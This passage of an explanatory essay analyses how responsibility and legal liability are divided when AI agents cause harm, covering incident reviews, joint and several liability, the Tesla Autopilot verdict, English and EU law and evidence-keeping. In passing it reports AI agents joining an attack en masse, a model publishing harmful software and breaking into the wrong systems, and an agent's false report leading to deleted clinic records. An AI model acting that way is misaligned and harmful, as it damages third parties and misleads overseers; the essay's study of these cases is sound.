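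Responsibility for OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face would be much harder to divide. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Probably none of the 700 was individually necessary, so the but-for test would clear all of them, and equal shares would give each about 0.14 per cent of the responsibility.

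### Who did the investigating

Anthropic was judging its own models, tests and training decisions. Its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results and couldn't check every classification by hand. They sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check the company's interpretation. Irregular also had an interest in the diagnosis, because the companies that make the models are its customers. It concluded that the matching-name incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model.

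Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

METR's other recent work shows how much a review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

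Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. The investigators stand by their findings but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB didn't have that worry when it investigated Uber, because it has legal powers to obtain evidence without a company's invitation.

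AISI's review is independent of the model's developer, but AISI itself designed the test and chose to allow internet access. AISI didn't use the model's faults to excuse its own. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which makes containment the tester's responsibility.

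## Liability: who pays the victim and who pays whom afterwards

An incident review can find fault with several parties and still leave the people they harmed without compensation. A court that awards compensation has to decide whom the victim can collect from and how the parties who owe the money divide the cost among themselves. The formal measures mostly help with dividing the cost, but victims usually care more about whom they can collect from.

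### One loss of 100 under different rules

Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of 100. A court finds the developer 20 per cent at fault, the deployer 50 per cent and the user 30 per cent. The user is insolvent and can't pay anything.

Under joint and several liability, each party at fault owes the victim the whole loss of 100, though the victim can't collect more than that in total. The victim will probably claim against whoever has the most money or the best insurance. If that is the deployer, it pays the 100 and then claims contribution from the other parties for their shares. The developer pays the deployer 20 and the user pays nothing, so the deployer bears 80.

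If the victim had chosen the developer, the developer would have paid 100, recovered 50 from the deployer and borne the other 50. It seems arbitrary for the victim's choice to move 30 from one company to the other, so some courts spread an insolvent party's share over the rest in proportion to their fault. The deployer then bears about 71 and the developer about 29.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects 20 from the developer and 50 from the deployer, and loses 30.

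The two rules differ in who carries the risk that a party at fault can't pay. Supporters of joint and several liability argue that a careless company should carry this risk before a blameless victim does. Critics usually object that a party with 1 per cent of the fault may have to pay all the damages, and many American states have abolished or limited the rule for that reason.

The victim may be at fault too. Under comparative fault, which English lawyers call contributory negligence, the court reduces the award by the victim's share. If the victim kept no backups and was 20 per cent at fault, and the others split the remaining 80 per cent in the same proportions as before, the developer would bear 16 per cent of the loss, the deployer 40 per cent and the user 24 per cent.

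| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, deployer pays first | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Joint and several, user's share spread | 100 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| Several | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Joint and several, victim 20% at fault, deployer pays first | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20 |
| Several, victim 20% at fault | 56 | 16 | 40 | 44 |

Under joint and several liability, each party answers to the victim for the whole harm, as Kiener thinks responsible people should. The parties then divide the loss among themselves in shares that add up to the total, as Shapley values do. The rule combines two ideas that seemed to conflict earlier.

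English courts decide how much the victim recovers before they divide liability between the defendants. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), a pedestrian walked onto a crossing against the lights and two careless drivers hit him. The trial judge thought all three equally to blame and awarded the pedestrian two-thirds of his loss. The House of Lords thought he should get half, because a court should weigh the victim's fault against the defendants' conduct as a whole. The same approach would stop a victim's award from changing merely because someone described one piece of software as two agents.

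### Harms with more causes than they needed

Before a court divides liability, the victim normally has to show that each defendant's carelessness caused the loss. Suppose that in the vote case, three companies each supplied one careless reviewing agent. Each company can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without its agent's approval, so under the but-for test the victim's claim would fail against all three.

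American law makes an exception when each of two acts would have been enough alone to cause the harm, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats both acts as causes. One of its illustrations has the same structure as the vote case. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. The force of any two would have been enough, but one person's would not. The *Restatement* treats each person as a cause of the car's destruction, as does the NESS test.

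English law reaches this result through the idea of material contribution. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement on non-deliberate harm caused by AI. The statement isn't binding, but courts will probably consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises its account of material contribution. The doctrine applies when several parties, each in breach of a duty, contribute to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The vote case fits this description. In such cases, the victim has to show only that a party's conduct materially contributed to the harm. According to the statement, there is no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI.

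The statement's own example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe it, fits less well. Two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. If neither discharge would have been enough alone, each was necessary, and the ordinary but-for test already counts both as causes. The special rule becomes useful when there is a third plant and any two discharges would have been enough.

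The rule is also unnecessary if one company supplied all three reviewing agents. The release would not have happened without that company's conduct as a whole, so the company can't excuse itself for one agent's conduct by pointing to another's.

In *Fairchild*, a House of Lords case from 2002, several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Medical science couldn't show which employer's asbestos had caused it. The court allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. Unlike in cases of material contribution, where the court knows that every party added something to the harm, some of these employers may have added nothing.

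The next dispute was over how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to a share based on the risk it had created. Many employers had gone out of business by the time their workers fell ill, so under this rule victims would have recovered much less than their full loss. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within three months, and a victim can again claim the whole loss from any one of the employers.

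Suppose three suppliers' agents all carelessly obtained access to a patient's treatment plan, one of them corrupted it, and nobody can establish which. *Fairchild* might help the patient, and Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists it among the ways English courts could deal with such difficulties. But courts have not extended it beyond personal injury (A&O Shearman, *AI liability*), so a company that lost its database in the same way would have a much weaker claim.

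### What goes into the percentages

The *Restatement* gives American courts two factors for setting shares: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including what the party knew about the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires only a just and equitable division that reflects each party's responsibility, but in practice judges weigh much the same factors. The taskforce applies them to victims too, basing any reduction in damages on both the victim's degree of fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

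The first factor is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness. In the earlier example, the approver with 400 commands to read scored 0.166 and the deployer 0.754. A court that turned those scores into shares would give her 18 per cent and the deployer 82. If reading the commands had been no burden to her, her score would have been 0.664, and the split would be 47 to 53. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner didn't design their scores to be shares, and her employer would normally pay for her carelessness anyway. Still, the split can depend heavily on how much of a burden a judge thinks careful reading would have been.

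Causal strength is harder to match with a formal measure. In the handover case, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both give the three parties equal scores, so neither ranks one link as stronger. Lawyers who call a link strong often seem to mean that the act was close to the harm, or that the harm was an obvious result of it. Baron and colleagues would advise them to argue about those facts directly. Causal strength has a clearer meaning when it refers to a measurable quantity, such as kilograms of pollutant.

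Courts also leave out many parties that the causal measures include. A developer whose act was necessary for the loss pays nothing if it owed the victim no duty and no strict liability rule applies to it. In the worked example, removing the developer leaves the deployer with five-eighths of the fault and the user with three-eighths. Under several liability, the developer then pays 20 less, the deployer pays 12.5 more, and the victim collects 62.5 instead of 70.

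### A driver and a carmaker

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held a driver and Tesla each partly responsible for a fatal crash. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but needs the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Claims Journal, 2026). His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

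The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, but juries don't explain their percentages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main complaints about the car's design were that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for the parked SUV and that Tesla had given inadequate warnings.

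The jury valued the harm at $129 million: $35 million for Benavides's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports. Tesla's 33 per cent came to about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, so he won't pay his 67 per cent, according to Reuters (2025). Florida has mostly replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so the victims can't collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla and have only his settlement to cover it.

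The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and don't depend on its share of the harm. Tesla's total bill was about $243 million, nearly twice the value the jury put on the harm, although Tesla was found only one-third responsible.

A finding that Tesla was 33 per cent at fault can bring an injured bystander tens of millions of dollars, but in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing from Tesla. Marquette University Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

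Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. His inattention was therefore a but-for cause, but he was the sole cause only if the crash would have happened even with a better design.

Tesla has a good argument on that point, which is that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped and that the plaintiffs' experts were guessing when they said other features would have changed McGee's behaviour. If the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road, knowing he was driving unaided, and the car wouldn't have needed to stop itself. But he might have reached for the phone anyway. Nobody can test this by rerunning McGee's drive with one thing changed,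 as Anthropic could do hundreds of times with its models.

If the jury was right that both parties were necessary, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. The two-to-one split must then reflect something else, presumably McGee's more obvious carelessness. An even split would have raised Tesla's part of the compensation by $21.9 million, to $64.5 million. Mock jurors were better at ranking parties than at choosing exact shares, so the jury's finding that McGee was more responsible than Tesla deserves more trust than the exact split that produced this difference.

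In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined in July, argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and warns that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has made arguments to the appeals court that overlap with a state bill to limit these manufacturers' liability. The bill died in committee in March.

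The business groups' warning is less convincing because the plaintiffs complained not only about missing features but also about where Tesla let people use the feature it had added. A company can avoid liability for the latter by restricting where the feature can be used, without removing it.

### Whom a victim can claim from in England

The taskforce's statement is mostly about the first question, whom the victim can claim from. It starts from the position that an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't itself be liable. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability means being liable for another person's wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

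In the dental example, the company would be liable for its employee's approval of the deletion if that approval was careless. It wouldn't automatically be liable for the agent's false report. The clinics would have to show that the company itself had been careless, perhaps by giving the agents a password with such broad access, or that it had broken its contract with the clinics. The statement predicts that contracts will settle most disputes within an AI supply chain. But the clinics' contract may not help them much if it limits what the company owes.

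Some duties are non-delegable, meaning they stay with a party even if it hands the work to someone else. The statement's example is a hospital trust in England's National Health Service that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, and A&O Shearman says the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer. This is good for patients, who don't need to know how the tool works or who built which part.

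A non-delegable duty may still leave the patient uncompensated. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it as making one party liable for the *negligence* of whoever does the work. If the developer was careful and the tool made a mistake anyway, it isn't clear from this description that the patient would recover anything. Such duties are also rare. They arise in places like hospitals, schools and prisons, and a company that tidies appointment databases probably doesn't owe one.

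A victim can also claim directly from a developer, but the chance of success depends on what the developer built. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool would make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A company that develops a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman warns that this leaves a "squeezed middle" of companies that build products on someone else's model. They may be liable to their customers but unable to recover any of the cost from the model's developer.

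The statement is harder to interpret for agents that act by themselves. As Pinsent Masons quotes it, a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But A&O Shearman also reports an acknowledgement that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. The two are compatible, because more autonomous systems do more things that nobody foresaw. The outcome would then depend on how broadly a court describes "acts of that kind". For example, hardly anyone could have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish harmful software in a public repository, but it was much easier to foresee that a model told to break into computers might break into the wrong ones.

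The personal injury lawyers' association APIL raised a related worry about the draft. If a court treated an AI's behaviour as a new intervening act that breaks the chain of causation, the developer's earlier choices would no longer count, and injured people would have nobody to claim from. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the final statement's reassuring comparison with children, whose acts courts don't usually treat as breaking the chain, even when they are deliberate. The comparison makes sense as policy, since neither a child nor an AI agent can usually pay, but a court may not follow it.

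Users can also lose part of their compensation. Mishcon de Reya cites the statement's example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing it involves serious and avoidable hazards. Pinsent Masons adds the example of a user who ignores warnings or doesn't step in when errors first appear. Reducing compensation seems fair where the user had a real chance to notice the errors, but a court should not reduce the award of a business whose staff had no useful information on the screen.

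Under the statement, a developer that sends out updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage developers from fixing risks. A&O Shearman replies that a developer that stops updating makes harm more likely and would be in a worse position if a court found a duty anyway. This is probably right for a developer that expects to owe a duty, but it is less persuasive for one with a good chance of owing none.

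### Why shares of a loss give too little reason for care

Even a fair division of the loss can leave every party too careless. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved the underlying result for partners who share what they produce. The same reasoning applies to parties who share a loss.

Suppose a developer and a deployer would together cause expected losses of 100 a year if neither took care. Each could take a precaution that costs 30 and reduces the expected loss by 40. Both precautions are worth taking because they would lower the total cost from 100 to 80, made up of 60 for the precautions and 20 in remaining expected losses.

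If the two companies split every loss equally, each saves only 20 by spending 30, so neither takes the precaution and the total cost stays at 100. If the deployer bears three-quarters of the loss, its precaution is just worth the money, but the developer, with one-quarter, now saves only 10. For both precautions to be worth the money, each company would have to bear at least 75 per cent of the loss, for a total of at least 150 per cent.

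The general version applies when parties can take a little more or a little less care. Let sᵢ(L) be what party i pays when the loss is L. A party takes the right amount of care only if it pays the full cost of each extra unit of loss, so that

sᵢ′(L) = 1 for every party i

But if the payments always add up to the loss, then

Σ sᵢ(L) = L, and therefore Σ sᵢ′(L) = 1

With two parties, the slopes would have to add up to 2 and to 1 at the same time. No choice of percentages avoids this, whether they come from a jury, the Shapley value or a contract. The problem gets worse as the chain gets longer, because the average share shrinks.

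Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the parties better incentives here than the Shapley value does. It assigns each necessary party a degree of responsibility of 1, so charging by degree would make each pay for the full loss. Both parties would then have full reason to prevent an accident, but the victim would receive too much and might have less reason to avoid one. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps the surplus. A regulator could do this by collecting fines on top of compensation. Punitive damages also make defendants pay more than victims lost, although in the Tesla case the plaintiffs would receive the money.

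Holmström's result assumes that nobody can observe how much care each party took, only the final loss. Courts can often find out how careful each party was. Suppose a court makes careless parties pay the whole loss and careful ones nothing. Taking care is then cheaper for each company whatever the other does. If the deployer takes its precaution and the developer doesn't, the developer saves the 30 its own precaution would have cost but pays the remaining expected loss of 60. If both skip their precautions and split the loss, each pays 50, when either could have spent 30 on its precaution and owed nothing.

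This is the main economic argument for fault-based liability. It depends on the court knowing which precautions were worth taking, which is difficult when the technology is a year old and industry practice may be poor. Fault-based liability also leaves the victim with the remaining expected loss of 20 when everyone was careful. A company that has done just enough to count as careful has no reason to run fewer agents, although every extra agent adds some risk.

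A strict rule that makes one party pay for everything solves some of these problems. If the deployer always pays, it takes its own precaution and will also pay the developer up to 40 to take the other precaution, which costs 30. The court doesn't need to judge whether anyone was careful, and the victim always has someone to claim from.

For this to work, the deployer must be able to check that the developer did what the deployer paid for, or make the developer cover losses that come from the model. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a dental software company buying access to a popular model probably can't. A small company also has little reason to guard against losses far larger than everything it owns. Insurance would protect the victims, but it weakens the incentive to take care unless the insurer charges careful companies less. Strict liability also makes blameless parties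 pay.

### New rules in Europe, America and Singapore

The EU imposes strict liability for some harms. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that AI developers count as manufacturers. English law's strict liability rule is narrower and probably doesn't cover AI supplied purely as software.

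If several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive lets the victim claim the whole amount from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed, although the victim's own fault can reduce the award. National law governs how the companies divide the amount afterwards.

The Directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI agents cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money, and contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its agent's losses with the customer. Destroyed data is covered only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so the twelve dental clinics would get nothing for their appointment books.

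Product liability also wouldn't help much with the security tests of 2026. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, and one of the models that broke into a real company was an unreleased research model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes harm during testing as one reason for the current calls for new European rules.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash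 over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

California's AB 316 takes a smaller step. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable, for example because nobody could have known that an agent would make that decision. The law therefore blocks one way of creating a responsibility gap, in which every human party blames the AI, but doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't already.

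The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This seems well suited to cases like Mythos 5, where the fault persisted when the surroundings changed. It would suit the handover case less well if it let a deployer with a careless password policy leave the developer to pay. A right of contribution would solve most of that problem by letting the developer recover part of the payment from the deployer.

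Singapore has so far relied on voluntary guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) asks organisations to set out who is responsible for what along the chain of companies behind an agent, and to keep humans meaningfully accountable. It doesn't decide who pays, but companies that follow it would give a court an agreed list of duties to start from, making fault easier to judge.

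*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that none of this requires a new legal system, because courts adjusted existing rules to the internet without replacing them. That is probably true of the rules on causation and contribution, which already cover the three test cases reasonably well. It is less clear that judges can fix statutory exclusions, such as the treatment of pure software in England or professional data in the EU.

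### When nobody kept the messages

All of these rules depend on evidence, and in a chain of agents, different companies often hold different parts of it. Suppose one supplier runs the first agent in the handover case and another runs the second. The first supplier deleted its logs. The second supplier kept a record of the command that deleted the clinics' records, but not of the message that led to it. The clinics can prove that their records are gone, but not whether the first agent made a false report or the second misread a true one.

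English courts treat such uncertainty differently depending on its cause. If the AI's workings are too opaque for anyone to explain, a court might consider *Fairchild*. If the evidence is missing because a defendant wrongly failed to keep it, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere calls this "claimant benevolence" and gives the example of a developer that should have recorded certain inputs but didn't.

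The words "ought to have" matter because the clinics can't rely on the messages' absence if neither supplier had a duty to keep them. A supplier might therefore decide that it is safer to keep nothing. This problem is smaller if industry standards or contracts require logs, because a missing log is then evidence of a breach.

The EU Directive gives claimants more help in the cases it covers. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company with poor records may therefore pay for a harm it didn't cause. That is a real drawback, but the company, unlike the victim, could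 have prevented it by keeping better logs.

The Tesla trial shows how much can depend on recovering the data. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having crucial information from the crash, and that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who found it. Tesla says in its motion that the court rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and argues that it was unfair to let the jury hear about the data. Both accounts can be true, because a company can lose track of evidence without hiding it, and the victim still needs an expensive expert to recover it.

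A&O Shearman notes that simulations with different inputs or safeguards may help to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. This is a lower standard than proving exactly what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier rerun example, the second agent ordered the deletion in only 50 of 1,000 runs without the false report. On that evidence, a court could reasonably find that the report caused the deletion.

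The suppliers need the same records to claim contribution from each other. If the second supplier has paid the clinics in full, it must show that the first agent sent the false report. A court that was lenient with the clinics may not be as lenient with a company that failed to save its own incoming messages. Each supplier should therefore keep what its agent received as well as what it sent. The second supplier could then prove its claim even if the first had deleted its logs.
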